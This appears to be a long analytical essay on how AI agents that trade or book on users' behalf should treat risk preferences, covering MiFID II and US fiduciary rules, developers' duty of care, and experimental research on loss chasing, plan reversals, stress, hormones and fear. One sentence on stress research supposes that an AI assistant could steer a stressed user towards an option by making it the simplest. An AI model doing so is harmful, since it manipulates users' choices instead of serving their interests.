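Financial advisers distinguish a client's willingness to take risks from her capacity to bear losses. Suppose the investor can lose $1,100 before she has trouble paying her rent. On Thursday she could absorb a 12 per cent fall in her $9,100 of shares, but only a 6 per cent fall if she doubled her stake. These limits are the same whether she feels bold or frightened. The saver may have the opposite problem, with secure wages and fifteen years to recover from a loss but no willingness to risk one.

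In the European Union, the MiFID II directive requires firms that give investment advice or manage portfolios to find out about a client's risk tolerance and ability to bear losses, as well as her goals, knowledge and experience. A regulation under the directive makes the firm responsible for this assessment even when an automated system carries it out. If nothing suits the client, the firm must not recommend a product to her or trade on her behalf.

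In the United States, automated advisers registered as investment advisers owe their clients a fiduciary duty, which includes giving advice in the client's best interest based on a reasonable understanding of her objectives. Brokers must also act in a retail customer's best interest when they recommend an investment, taking account of her finances, need for ready cash, time horizon and risk tolerance. In 2017, Securities and Exchange Commission staff suggested that automated advisers flag inconsistent answers to their questionnaires, which might catch a client who sounds cautious in one answer and bold in another.

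Under these rules, a client's capacity limits how much risk an adviser may recommend, whatever the client's attitude, but attitude still counts within that limit. An adviser should not recommend a risky portfolio to a bold client with no savings, but can recommend a cautious one to a wealthy client who hates losses.

The rules also govern advice much more than orders. An EU firm that only carries out a client's own order for ordinary listed shares can generally skip the assessment if it tells the client it is doing so, and the US rule for brokers covers recommendations but not trades that customers choose unprompted. The investor could therefore double her stake through a trading app, although an adviser who knew about her rent should not suggest it.

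### What developers owe their users

Clatterbuck and colleagues argue that developers have a *duty of care*, meaning they must take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. They draw on *Donoghue v Stevenson*, the case behind much of modern negligence law. A developer who knows an agent takes dangerous risks and does too little about it is reckless, like someone who drives with brakes they know are faulty. One who never tests the agent is negligent, like a driver who never has their brakes checked.

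To meet this duty, developers should test agents with different risk settings before release and publish the results in a form that users can understand. For a travel agent, the results might include how many flights its users missed and how long they waited at airports. Clatterbuck and colleagues take US workplace pensions as a model. Those plans must show members how investments without a fixed return performed over one, five and ten years, alongside a market index, in a format that makes the options easy to compare. A user who has this information when choosing a setting takes on some responsibility for the risk.

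Some settings may be too extreme to offer. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a financial assistant so bold that it puts all of a client's money into lottery tickets or fashionable cryptocurrencies. They doubt that selling it would be responsible, though they accept that limiting users' choices for their own good is controversial. They give no general test for when a setting becomes reckless, because that depends on the stakes and the type of decision.

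An agent harms the investor when it loses her money or exposes her to an unreasonable chance of losing it. If risk attitudes matter in themselves, taking risks she does not endorse may also count as harm. The duty of care would then give developers a reason to match each user's attitude, and a fixed standard could violate that duty.

The main objection to a single standard is that it treats different people the same way. Developers can partly answer this by adjusting for how much each user can afford to lose, so that a pensioner living on her savings and a young doctor do not get the same portfolio. But Nate and Kate, the two diners, could have the same income, and a single standard would still give one of them a booking they would not have made.

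A default that looks neutral does not avoid this problem. Clatterbuck and colleagues note that developers have to decide whether it is worse to expose users to losses or to deprive them of gains, and that this decision will reflect the developers' own attitudes to risk. Letting users choose from a few settings helps, but those settings cannot match everyone, and a standard that users choose still depends on their attitudes.

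## After gains and losses, do people change their minds or abandon their plans?

The investor gave her Thursday order after losing $900 on paper. If losses often make people bolder than they planned to be, an agent should expect many orders like hers. Even then, she may have changed her mind, so that Sunday's limit no longer reflects what she wants, or she may be abandoning a plan she would still defend if the agent asked differently.

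### House money, breaking even and cashing out

In *Gambling with the House Money and Trying to Break Even*, Thaler and Johnson (1990) describe two effects from experiments with real money. The *house-money effect* is that people are more willing to take risks after a gain, as if the winnings still belonged to the casino. The *break-even effect* is that, after a loss, people are especially drawn to a gamble that could bring them back to where they started. Someone who is down $900 might refuse a coin toss for $100 but accept one for $900. Doubling the stake appeals to the investor for the same reason.

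Some later studies found *loss chasing*, in which people take more risk after a loss to win it back, while others found that losses made people more cautious. Imas (2016), in *The Realization Effect*, argued that these studies had mixed paper losses, where the position is still open, with realized losses, which selling or cashing out has made final. Imas found that people took more risk after a paper loss and less after a realized one.

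In *Closing a mental account*, Merkle, Müller-Dethard and Weber (2020) repeated the main experiment with 203 people. Each participant could stake up to €2 on each of four rolls of a die. One lucky number paid seven times the stake, and the other five lost it. Each euro staked returned about €1.17 on average, so staking less meant earning less on average. After the third roll, the experimenters paid some participants what they had earned so far but did not yet pay the others. Everyone then chose a stake for the last roll.

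In Imas's original experiment, people with paper losses staked an average of 38 cents more on that roll than people with realized losses. In the replication, the difference was 16 cents, which was not statistically significant. Participants became more cautious after a realized loss, but Merkle and colleagues could not confirm that paper losses made anyone bolder, which is the finding that matters for the investor. The effect was clearer after gains. People staked 22 cents more when their winnings were on paper than when they were realized, and hardly any of them staked more than they had won.

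The kind of gamble matters too. The die is positively skewed, meaning it offers a small chance of a large gain against a likely small loss. Merkle and colleagues ran two more experiments, with 304 people in total, using gambles that were either symmetric or negatively skewed (a likely small gain against an unlikely large loss). They found no significant difference between paper and realized results, and no loss chasing. In Nielsen (2019), *Dynamic risk preferences under realized and paper outcomes*, participants tended to choose negatively skewed lotteries, and they took more risk after a gain and less after a loss. A broad share fund that usually rises slowly and occasionally crashes looks more like those lotteries than like the die, so Nielsen's result may be the closest match to the frightened saver's situation.

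Prospect theory explains the effect of cashing out as a shift in the reference point, which for the investor moves from $10,000 to $9,100. An agent could use this shift by selling her shares first and then asking whether she wants to buy $18,200 of the same shares. Apart from trading costs, this is the same choice as doubling her stake, but she might well answer differently.

### Chasing at the poker table

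Gamblers also chase losses outside the laboratory. In *More skill, less bias?*, Lambrecht (2023) studied records of two-player PokerStars poker tournaments with entry fees of $3.50 or $60, and classed the 200 most frequent players in each of three datasets by when they stopped playing. Chasers were more likely to continue a session when they were behind than when they were ahead, while players with a house-money pattern did the opposite.

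The chasers were better at poker, played more often and earned more than the players who showed neither pattern, but chasing cut their profits by about half. An agent therefore can't assume that a successful trader doesn't chase.

However, these records don't show what people planned to do. A professional who aims to earn a certain amount each day will also keep playing when behind and stop when ahead, as intended, so researchers can't tell whether people are departing from a plan without knowing what the plan was.

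### What 187,521 traders planned and did

Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues (2025) studied such plans in *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice*, using records from a broker that had collected them. Whenever customers opened a position, they had to set a loss limit and a gain limit, and the position would close automatically if it reached either. They could move the limits later or close the position by hand, and the broker recorded every change. The 2023 working paper covers 187,521 traders in more than 150 countries. Most of their positions were bets on exchange rates, usually with borrowed money, and the median position lasted 3.6 hours.

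Heimer and colleagues call a plan *loss-exit* if the loss limit is closer to the purchase price than the gain limit, so the trader plans to stop early after losses and carry on after gains. In a *gain-exit* plan, the gain limit is closer. Among the traders, 46 per cent usually set loss-exit plans and 32 per cent usually set gain-exit plans. The other 22 per cent usually kept the broker's default, with both limits equally far from the purchase price.

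The traders then did the reverse. They most often responded to a losing position by moving its loss limit further away, and to a winning position by closing it by hand before it reached the gain limit. At the start, the median position's gain limit was 3.94 percentage points further from the purchase price than its loss limit, taking borrowed money into account. By the time the position closed, the loss limit was 5.46 points further away than the gain limit. Fewer than 40 per cent of positions ended in a loss, but the losses were much larger than the gains.

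Economists had long known that investors sell winners sooner than losers, a habit called the *disposition effect*. The broker's records show that many of these traders had planned to do the opposite.

The records can't show why. A trader who moves her loss limit may have seen news that makes a recovery more likely, although a position that lasts a few hours leaves less time for news. This explanation is hard to rule out. *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency* shows that, for a common class of preferences, researchers who compare choices made before and after new information can reject consistency only if the later ranking of two options always reverses the earlier one. Some traders may also have had no real plan and entered two numbers because the broker required them.

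### The same reversal with coin tosses

In the laboratory, Heimer and colleagues could fix the odds and tell everyone what they were. They offered 295 people a fair coin toss for 50 cents, with an average payoff of zero, and divided them into three groups:

| Group | People | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| One-Shot | 97 | Accept or refuse a single toss |
| Sequential | 99 | Toss up to 26 times, deciding after each result whether to go on |
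| Hard Plan | 99 | Set a gain limit and a loss limit first, then toss up to 26 times with no way to change them |

Of the people in the Hard Plan group who chose to play, 84 per cent set a loss-exit plan and 7 per cent set a gain-exit plan. On average, they planned to stop after losing $4.20 or winning $7.99.

The Sequential group, which made no plans, behaved quite differently. The cleanest comparison is between people who won the first toss and people who lost it, because chance alone decides who wins. Under the binding plans, first-toss winners were 12 percentage points more likely than losers to keep playing beyond the third round. In the Sequential group, winners were 27 points less likely than losers to do so, though the gap was no longer statistically significant from the seventh round on.

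This is good evidence that planning and acting lead to different choices. The difference is harder to attribute to new information, since past coin tosses don't help predict later ones. Some players may still have felt that a win was due after a loss, but that would be a false belief, not a new attitude to risk. Chasing appeared here with a symmetric gamble, although Merkle and colleagues found none with theirs. The length of the game may explain the different results. With 26 tosses, a player can combine symmetric gambles into a positively skewed one by quitting early after losses, but four rounds leave much less room for that.

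The experiment compares one group's plans with another group's behaviour, however, so it doesn't show anyone breaking a plan of their own.

### Limits that bind and limits that don't

In a further experiment, Heimer and colleagues asked 149 people to set limits before they knew whether the limits would bind. The researchers then told some participants that they could carry on after reaching a limit. When these participants reached one, 80.7 per cent carried on. A soft commitment, which the person can change later, did little to hold them to their plans.

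People seem to have some idea that they need help sticking to their plans. In the main experiment, 94 of the 99 people in the Hard Plan group chose to start playing, compared with 81 of the 99 in the Sequential group. Heimer and colleagues conclude that some people know they will depart from their plans and value a commitment that stops them. One of the other explanations they tested was that some people might have thought a clever plan would raise their average winnings, but telling people clearly that no plan could do so made no difference to how many played.

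The soft limits complicate this conclusion, because people were about as willing to start playing when they knew their limits were soft as when they knew the limits were hard. Heimer and colleagues call this an "illusion of commitment", meaning that people expect a soft limit to hold them when it won't. But the result also fits a simpler explanation, that people like to have a plan and don't much care whether it binds them. If that is right, the higher number of players in the Hard Plan group is weak evidence that anyone wanted to be bound. Charging people for a binding limit would have been a stronger test.

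On either explanation, a soft limit can do harm. Someone who would otherwise stay out of a risky market may enter it because she has set a limit, and then ignore the limit when she reaches it. Heimer and colleagues raise this worry about a European rule under MiFID II, which requires firms to tell clients when their portfolio has fallen 10 per cent since the start of the quarter. They predict that most clients will ignore the warning, and that some will take more risk because they expect to receive it. They haven't tested either prediction, but the experiment makes both plausible. The investor's agent should at least tell her on Sunday whether she can cancel the limit on Thursday, because she may buy fewer shares if she knows she can.

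People kept to their plans more often in Ebert and Voigt (2023), *Eliciting Stopping Times*. The 400 participants could toss a coin up to five times for 25 pence. They first marked on a diagram whether they would stop or go on at each total they might reach. Then they played ten games with the diagram in front of them and could depart from it at any point. They followed their plans in about 86 per cent of their choices. When they departed from them, they tended to stop earlier than planned when ahead and go on longer when behind, as the traders did.

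The results of the two experiments conflict less than the figures of 86 and 80.7 per cent suggest. Ebert and Voigt counted every choice, including the many in which players had planned to continue and still wanted to. Heimer and colleagues counted only people who had reached a limit and whose plan was therefore to stop. Occasional departures from a plan also add up. If each choice had an independent 14 per cent chance of a departure, only about 55 per cent of players would keep to the plan for four choices.

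Still, the design of Ebert and Voigt's experiment probably helped. The plan stayed on the screen, was the default for each choice, and could be as detailed as the player liked. Among people who planned to stop after losses, the most common plan was a limit that tightened as the game went on. These plans outnumbered fixed limits by about three to one. Someone who can only set one fixed limit may ignore it later because it was never quite what she wanted. An agent that offers the investor only "sell if it falls 10 per cent" could cause the same problem, and then mistake her sensible second thoughts for a loss of nerve or self-control.

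### How one formula produces both choices

Prospect theory offers one explanation for why people make a plan and then want to do the reverse. The finance scholar Nicholas Barberis had used it to predict this pattern, and Heimer and colleagues found that it fitted their results better than the other theories they compared. Two tosses are enough to show how it works.

Suppose a woman can toss a fair coin once or twice for $1 a time. She follows Tversky and Kahneman's formula with their median estimates, except that her loss aversion is 0.93 instead of 2.25. That figure makes a single toss worth exactly zero to her, so she has no reason to accept or refuse it. Before the first toss, she values her possible plans like this:

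| Plan | Possible results | Value to her |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after one toss | 50% +$1, 50% −$1 | 0 |
| Stop after a loss, go on after a gain | 25% +$2, 25% $0, 50% −$1 | +0.11 |
| Always toss twice | 25% +$2, 50% $0, 25% −$2 | +0.03 |
| Stop after a gain, go on after a loss | 50% +$1, 25% $0, 25% −$2 | −0.08 |

She chooses the second plan because it offers a one-in-four chance of winning $2, and probability weighting makes that chance loom large. A 25 per cent chance of a gain gets a weight of 0.29, while a 50 per cent chance of a loss gets only 0.45:

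0.29 × 2^0.88 − 0.93 × 0.45 ≈ 0.11

Now she tosses the coin. If she still counts from where she began, her options are worth:

| First toss | Stop | Go on |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | −0.93 | −0.77 |
| Gain | 1.00 | 0.77 |

She reverses her plan, preferring to go on after a loss and stop after a gain. After the gain, her chance of reaching $2 has risen from 25 to 50 per cent. The formula underweights a 50 per cent chance, so going on no longer attracts her as it did when she made the plan. Diminishing sensitivity also makes her more willing to gamble after the loss and more cautious after the gain. If she cannot commit herself in advance, she ends up following the last plan in the first table. She valued that plan at −0.08 before she started, so she would not have played if she had foreseen this.

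Her formula is the same throughout, so in one sense her attitude to risk has not changed, but her risk premium has. She would give up about 25 cents of average payoff to avoid the second toss after a gain, and about 18 cents to have it after a loss. If she cashed out her loss and began counting afresh, she would again be indifferent about taking the second toss.

She is willing to start only because her loss aversion is mild. With the median figure of 2.25, the second plan would be worth about −0.49 and she would refuse. A longer game allows more lopsided plans, which can tempt even people who dislike losses that much. The reversal after the first toss does not depend on the figure, because after a loss both options are losses, and loss aversion multiplies both by the same amount.

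Other theories can produce similar plans. *Optimal Stopping in a Dynamic Salience Model* (2023) derives loss-exit plans from salience theory, in which people give extra weight to outcomes that stand out. So a good fit to prospect theory doesn't prove that its particular weights drive people's behavior.

### Which choice is the mistake?

Heimer and colleagues want to say that departing from the plan leaves people worse off, so they need a reason to judge the behaviour by the plan rather than the reverse. They accept that psychological quirks shape both, so they turn to Bernheim and Rangel's approach. It sets mistakes aside and treats the remaining choices as *welfare-relevant*, meaning that they deserve deference when someone else judges what is good for the person.

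Asking the same question in different words can reveal mistakes. Heimer and colleagues ran another experiment, with 160 people, which began like the Sequential game. After the first toss, they asked participants for the most they were willing to lose and to gain in total, counting the result so far, instead of asking whether they wanted to go on. The available choices were the same as before. For example, someone who had lost 50 cents could stop by giving 50 cents as the most she would lose.

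With this wording, the reversal disappeared. People named gains nearly three times as large as the losses they would accept, and those who had just won did not differ significantly from those who had just lost. Their choices resembled the binding plans in the main experiment, even though they chose after seeing the first result. Heimer and colleagues conclude that the plan is the better guide to people's welfare and that departing from it later makes them worse off. On that basis, they estimate from simulations that a person who could foresee the departure would pay up to 166 per cent of the stake on a single toss for a binding commitment.

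The study does weaken one defence of the Thursday order, which is that a loss simply gives people a new attitude to risk. That is hard to maintain if one change of wording brings the old attitude back. If an agent asks only "Do you want to double your stake?", its wording may influence the answer as much as the risk does.

But the researchers chose the wording. Asking for the most someone would lose and gain is very close to asking for a loss limit and a gain limit, which is how they collected the plans, so the two questions should produce similar answers. They argue that the total-based question directs attention to final results and away from the last toss. Focusing on final results may be a better way to think about money, but that is a judgment about how people ought to decide, and a player who cares about winning back what he has just lost could reject it. Sugden and his coauthors made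 a similar point about Joe's choice between cake and fruit. Evidence that people had misunderstood something, or that they disowned their round-by-round choices when they saw both sets of answers side by side, would help show that those choices are mistakes, but the study reports neither.

There is also reason to doubt the plan itself. In the two-toss example, the woman likes it only because she overweights a one-in-four chance. If she weighted every probability correctly and kept the rest of her formula, the plan would be worth slightly less than zero to her, while stopping after a gain and going on after a loss would be worth about +0.07. She would prefer the supposed mistake, whatever her level of loss aversion. An agent that corrected her probability weighting, as Bleichrodt and colleagues propose, but changed nothing else in her formula would therefore recommend chasing losses.

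The payoffs don't show whether the plan or the reversal is better either. In the example, both have an average payoff of zero and the same variance, a standard measure of spread. The plan leaves her behind half the time, but never by more than $1. The reversal leaves her behind only a quarter of the time, but by $2. The main experiment shows the same trade-off. The binding plans would have ended in a loss 48.6 per cent of the time, while people who decided as they went along lost 35.8 per cent of the time. Someone who mainly wants to finish ahead has a reason to prefer the reversal, while someone who fears a large loss has a reason to prefer the plan. A person who values each extra dollar less than the one before, and maximizes expected utility, would refuse to play at all.

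So the experiments support a narrower claim than the one Heimer and colleagues make. Many people plan to cut their losses and then don't, and how a question is asked can lead them to return to the plan. This doesn't show that the plan is good for them or that they would want it on full reflection. Keeping the investor's limit on Thursday still has to be justified by one of the arguments for following calm judgments, such as her consent to being bound or McClennen's resolute choice.

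The reframed question is still useful because it can separate the two possibilities in the investor's case. On Thursday, the agent could ask her the most she is willing to lose in total, including the $900 she has already lost. If she answers $1,000, doubling her stake conflicts with what she wants that same day, since another fall of about 5 per cent would take her total loss to $1,800. If she answers $3,000 and repeats the order, she has probably changed her mind.

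## Do stress and emotion change risk preferences or only make choices noisier?

People also take different risks from day to day even when they have neither gained nor lost anything. After a week of alarming news, the saver might order his agent to sell all his shares. The agent would receive the same order whether the saver now minds risk more than he did, minds it no more but thinks another fall is more likely, or has made a random error in choosing that he could have made on any day (*decision noise*).

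### How stable is a risk preference?

If risk preferences hardly change over the years, an instruction that breaks with a user's past choices probably reflects a passing state or a mistake. Researchers test how stable these preferences are by measuring the same people twice and calculating a retest correlation. The correlation is 1 if people keep exactly the same positions relative to one another, and 0 if the first result doesn't help predict the second.

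Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, gave 39 measures of risk-taking to 1,507 adults aged 20 to 36, and repeated them with 109 of the participants six months later. The average retest correlation was 0.68 when people described their own willingness to take risks, 0.65 when they reported how often they smoked, gambled or took other risks, and only 0.46 for behavioural tasks such as choosing between lotteries, although most of the tasks paid real money. A score for what the measures had in common, which drew mainly on the self-reports, had a retest correlation of 0.85.

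*A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is the largest survey of this evidence and covers much longer periods. It combined data on 358 measures and 579,114 respondents, some of them retested after 20 years. The share of the difference between people's results that was not random error was estimated at 61 per cent for self-described willingness to take risks, 60 per cent for reported activities and 25 per cent for behavioural tasks, which implies that about three-quarters of the difference on a typical task is noise.

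The measures also correlate only weakly with each other. Bagaïni and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.17 across all pairs of measures, and about 0.1 or less when the two measures were of different kinds. Frey and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.06 between self-descriptions and tasks. Differences in reliability explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in how well measures agreed, so noise is not the main reason for the weak correlations. Someone who calls himself cautious and then gambles in a task may be sincere, because the question and the task seem to capture largely different things.

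Risk preferences therefore seem fairly stable, at least as people describe their own. But a retest correlation only measures whether people keep their positions relative to one another. If a market crash made everyone more cautious by the same amount, the correlation would stay high. Large shifts that people share could therefore occur even when correlations are high over years, and it takes experiments to find out whether stress or fear causes them.

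### How noise imitates a shift

Suppose an agent offers a user ten choices between a safe option and a gamble, and the gamble improves from one choice to the next. A cautious user wants the safe option seven times. On each choice, though, he has a 0.2 probability of picking the option he doesn't want. His average number of safe choices is

7 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.2 = 6.2

A bold user who wants the safe option three times makes the same kind of error. Her average is

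3 × 0.8 + 7 × 0.2 = 3.8

The errors pull both of them towards five, so he looks bolder than he is and she looks more cautious.

If stress raises the probability of an error from 0.05 to 0.2 and does nothing else, the cautious user's average falls from 6.8 safe choices to 6.2. Most people in these experiments are cautious, so a researcher who counted only safe choices might report that stress makes people bolder.

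The design of the list can also make random errors look like risk aversion. *Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences* (Mechera-Ostrovsky, Heinke and colleagues, 2022) describes a set of ten choices between a safe option and a gamble, in which the gamble has the higher average payoff seven times. A risk-neutral person would take the safe option three times. Someone choosing at random would take it five times on average, so a researcher would class them as risk-averse. The researchers analysed 30 studies and found no credible link between cognitive ability and risk aversion. Individual studies may have reported links because people with lower cognitive scores made more errors on lists like this one. Studies of tired, distracted or stressed people face the same problem.

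When people work down a list of choices between a safe option and a gamble that keeps improving, anyone who has accepted the gamble should not go back to the safe option later. Researchers count these reversals as a measure of noise. They also use statistical models to separate slips, which can happen anywhere in the list, from misjudged close calls, which cluster around the point where the person switches. Misjudged close calls roughly cancel out if that point is near the middle of the list, but not if it is near the end, where there is plenty of room to switch too early and hardly any to switch too late.

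Excluding everyone who makes a reversal is not a good solution, because people who make many errors may differ from the rest in other ways, including their real attitude to risk.

### What stress does within the hour

Parslow and Rose (2022), in *Stress and risk*, aimed to measure noise and risk preference separately. They registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance and recruited 194 students in Amsterdam. Half of the students took the Trier Social Stress Test, a standard way to cause stress in a laboratory, in which they gave a speech for a mock job interview and then did mental arithmetic in front of cameras and an unresponsive panel in white coats. The others read a text and counted quietly. About 35 minutes after the start, everyone made 20 choices between pairs of coin tosses, and the researchers then paid out one of the choices.

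| | No stress | Stress |
|---|---|---|
| Safe choices (out of 20) | 12.67 | 13.16 |
| Reversals (out of 10) | 1.99 | 1.63 |

Neither difference was statistically significant. Parslow and Rose had expected stress to make people's choices riskier and noisier, but if anything the averages differed in the opposite direction. Both groups were clearly cautious, averaging more than the seven safe choices a risk-neutral person would have made.

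Stress could make some people bolder and others more timid without changing the average. That should have spread the stressed group's results further apart, but the two groups' standard deviations were almost the same (3.37 and 3.30). A small shift shared by everyone is harder to rule out, because the data are compatible with anything from about half a safe choice fewer under stress to one and a half more. Only about 53 per cent of participants showed a clear rise in cortisol, a hormone the body releases under stress, compared with the usual 70 to 80 per cent for this procedure.

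Earlier studies had mixed results. Parslow and Rose list 16 that used similar methods, only two of which discussed noise. Eight found more risk-taking under stress in at least one group of participants or type of gamble, six found more caution in at least one, and 15 found no significant effect in at least one. Many of these studies split small samples by sex, by gains and losses, or by whether participants' cortisol rose, which makes chance findings more likely.

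Few findings have held up, including those on differences between men and women. In *Acute Stress Increases Sex Differences in Risk Seeking* (Lighthall, Mather and Gorlick, 2009), people earned money by inflating an on-screen balloon that could burst. Stress made the men take more risk and the women less. Stressed women also made more safe choices in Parslow and Rose's experiment, but the researchers had not planned that comparison, and the difference was no longer significant once they modelled errors. Another of the 16 studies found more caution only among men whose cortisol had risen.

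Timing might explain some of the disagreement. Bendahan, Goette and colleagues (2016), in *Acute stress alters individual risk taking in a time-dependent manner*, put 352 people through the same speech-and-arithmetic procedure or a calm version of it. They then asked each person how likely a prize of 20 Swiss francs had to be for them to give up a guaranteed 10 francs for it. The calm group's answers averaged about 65 per cent. A lottery with that chance pays 13 francs on average, so their risk premium was about 3 francs. People who answered immediately after the first stressful task accepted a lower chance, so they were less risk-averse. Separate groups who answered 20 or 45 minutes after the start did not differ significantly from calm participants.

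Bendahan and colleagues describe a steady move from boldness to caution over the hour. The evidence for the early boldness is much stronger than the evidence for the later caution. The late group had also just done the arithmetic, so fading stress was not the only thing that could have affected its choices.

Noise could account for the early boldness too. Each person gave only one answer, so there were no reversals to count. Percentages named at random would average 50, below the calm group's 65, and would look bolder. A few flustered participants could therefore have lowered the average even if nobody's attitude to risk changed.

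This result does not contradict Parslow and Rose's, because Parslow and Rose tested people at a time when Bendahan and colleagues also found no effect. Sokol-Hessner, Raio and colleagues (2016), in *Acute stress does not affect risky monetary decision-making*, tested people sooner after stress. On each of two days, 120 people held an arm in either icy or lukewarm water for three minutes. About eight minutes later, they made 150 choices about money. The researchers estimated attitude to risk, loss aversion and consistency separately, and the icy water affected none of them. On the second day, participants' loss aversion rose from 2.22 to 2.57 and they chose more consistently, whether or not they had been stressed.

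One recent brain-imaging experiment found fewer risky choices straight after stress, the opposite of Bendahan and colleagues' result. *Making decisions immediately post-stress* points out that the safe option in that experiment was also the easier one, because it always paid, while the risky one required people to weigh different chances. Stressed people may have chosen the safe option to save effort, which would be neither random noise nor a change in their attitude to risk. This suggests that an AI assistant could push a stressed user towards an option by making it the simplest.

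Stress does not seem to make choices less consistent outside gambling either. In *The effects of acute and chronic stress on choice consistency* (2021), 144 people chose between foods before and after the speech-and-arithmetic test, and the results were strong evidence against any effect of short-term stress on consistency. People who reported long-lasting stress chose less consistently, but this finding was exploratory and does not show that the stress was the cause.

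### Hormones over minutes and over days

If stress changed risk preferences through cortisol, risk-taking should vary with cortisol levels. Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Unpacking the Link Between Hormonal Fluctuations and Risk-Taking*, combined 98 studies of three hormones. They found no association between cortisol and risk-taking among 3,933 participants. The estimate was −0.04 standard deviations, with a plausible range from −0.17 to 0.09.

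Researchers found that people with more testosterone or estradiol took slightly more risk, by 0.22 and 0.20 standard deviations respectively. A difference of 0.22 means that a person picked at random from a high-testosterone group would take more risk than one picked from a low-testosterone group about 56 per cent of the time.

Even that may overstate the link. *No relationship between testosterone and risk aversion* (Sanchez Rodriguez, Bailo and colleagues, 2026) reached the opposite conclusion a year later. It covered 52 studies with 17,340 participants and found practically no overall association, according to Hedrih (2026) in *The testosterone myth?*. Only studies that used lotteries showed a modest link. The two analyses included different kinds of evidence. For instance, the later one counted studies that inferred testosterone from finger length, and the earlier one counted impulsiveness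 and thrill-seeking as well as risk-taking. An agent that read a user's hormone levels from a wearable sensor would learn next to nothing about how much risk she wanted.

Raised cortisol may change risk preferences when it lasts for days. In *Cortisol shifts financial risk preferences* (2014), Kandasamy and colleagues gave 36 volunteers either the hormone or a placebo for eight days, and later switched them over. Neither the volunteers nor the staff knew who was taking which. The doses raised cortisol by about as much as the researchers had earlier measured in London traders when markets became more volatile. The first day's rise had little effect, but after eight days the volunteers were more risk-averse.

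The pill gave people no information about the economy, and the gambles had stated odds, so a change in beliefs is an unlikely explanation. But the experiment had only 36 participants and is the only one of its kind discussed here. Yuan and colleagues' average neither confirms nor refutes the result, because an average over many types of study can hide an effect that takes a week to appear. If the effect is real, it matters much more for someone saving through a long crisis than for an investor on one bad day.

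### Fear, anger and crashes

The evidence for a consistent shift in risk preferences is stronger for fear than for stress. In *Fear, Anger, and Risk* (2001), Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner used a problem devised by Tversky and Kahneman, in which people choose between two programmes to fight a deadly disease. People with fearful temperaments tended to choose the programme with a certain outcome, while people with angry temperaments tended to choose the gamble. In a separate experiment, Lerner and Keltner induced fear or anger and asked participants how likely they were to experience various good and bad events. The angry participants were more optimistic than the fearful ones, partly because they felt more in control.

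That experiment measured beliefs, so it shows that an angry person may take a risk because he thinks it will turn out well, even if he dislikes uncertainty as much as before. Lerner and colleagues found the same pattern in a larger study a few weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They induced fear or anger in a national sample of 973 Americans, and the angry ones expected fewer bad things to happen than the fearful ones.

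Experiments with stated odds come closer to isolating risk preferences, but their results are less consistent. Kugler, Connolly and Ordóñez (2012), in *Emotion, Decision, and Risk*, found that frightened people avoided risky lotteries more than angry people did, but that angry people were more cautious when the risk came from what another person might do. Ferrer, Lerner and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Effects of Anger on Risk-Taking*, found that anger increased risk-taking among men but not among women. Across many studies, fear tends to reduce risk-taking, but the average effect is modest, and frightened people also think bad outcomes are more likely.

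To study fear during a real crisis, the economists Luigi Guiso, Paola Sapienza and Luigi Zingales compared the answers that clients of an Italian bank gave in 2007 with those the same people gave in 2009, after the financial crash (*Time Varying Risk Aversion*, 2018). The clients had become substantially more risk-averse, both in how they described themselves and in the sure amount they would accept instead of a gamble with even odds. Even clients who had lost no money were more cautious, so lost wealth doesn't fully explain the change. But everybody had lived through the crisis, so there was no unaffected group for comparison.

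To test whether fear alone could have this effect, Guiso and colleagues showed some students a torture scene from the horror film *Hostel*. These students valued a gamble at 27 per cent less than other students did. The scene contained no information about money, and the odds were the same for everyone. This is the clearest evidence here that an emotion can change a risk preference for no relevant reason, though it comes from students watching one film.

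In *Evidence for Countercyclical Risk Aversion*, Cohn and colleagues (2015) showed 162 finance professionals either a booming or a crashing stock market and then let them invest in a risky asset. Those who had seen the crash were more fearful and invested less, even when they knew the odds. In a follow-up, students invested less when they faced the threat of painful electric shocks.

The effect of the market charts has not replicated in other groups. *Countercyclical risk aversion* (König-Kersting and Trautmann, 2018) found no effect on risk-taking among students, and *On the priming of risk preferences* (Alempaki, Starmer and Tufano, 2019) found no reliable effect among a broader range of people. A crashing chart may frighten only people whose jobs depend on markets, or the original result may have been partly luck.

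In *Market shocks and professionals' investment behavior* (2021), Christoph Huber, Jürgen Huber and Michael Kirchler gave finance professionals the same investment task in December 2019 and during the stock market crash of March 2020. The professionals invested 12 per cent less during the crash. Their price expectations had not changed, and they thought the asset was less risky than before, so a change in beliefs does not explain their caution. But in *Risk Preferences at the Time of COVID-19* (2020), Angrisani and colleagues compared professional traders and students before and during the pandemic and found no average change in either group's risk preferences.

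A real shift towards caution is plausible for the saver but far from certain, and he may well have also become more pessimistic. This research gives less support for a real shift towards risk-taking in the investor, because ordinary stress does not reliably make people bolder. The wish to win back a loss explains her order better than stress does, and anger might have contributed by making a rebound seem more likely.

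### What each explanation means for the agent

The three explanations matter to the agent because the four answers do not always disagree. Suppose the saver orders his agent to sell everything:

| The agent follows | If he minds risk more | If the order is noise | If he thinks a fall more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| What he wants now | Sell | Check that he means it | Correct any error, then do as he asks |
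| What he thinks in calmer moments | Keep to the plan | Keep to the plan | Keep to the plan, unless there is news it did not allow for |
| What he would want on full reflection | Sell only if the new attitude would survive reflection | Look for a pattern across many choices | Act on the most accurate odds |
| A standard independent of his attitude | Keep the risk his finances support | Keep the risk his finances support | Recalculate if the odds have really changed |

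His momentary and idealized preferences conflict most when he really does mind risk more. If a horror film had frightened him, an agent that follows his momentary preference would still sell, but one that follows his idealized preference would not, since the fear would presumably vanish once he noticed where it came from. The second agent would have more reason to sell if he had learned from the crash what losing money feels like.

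If the order is noise, even defenders of momentary preferences have no reason to act on it, because it does not express what he wants now. Asking again is an easy remedy. If each answer independently has a 20 per cent chance of being a slip, he will slip twice in a row only 4 per cent of the time. Asking again helps much less if the order comes from fear, because he will probably still be afraid a minute later.

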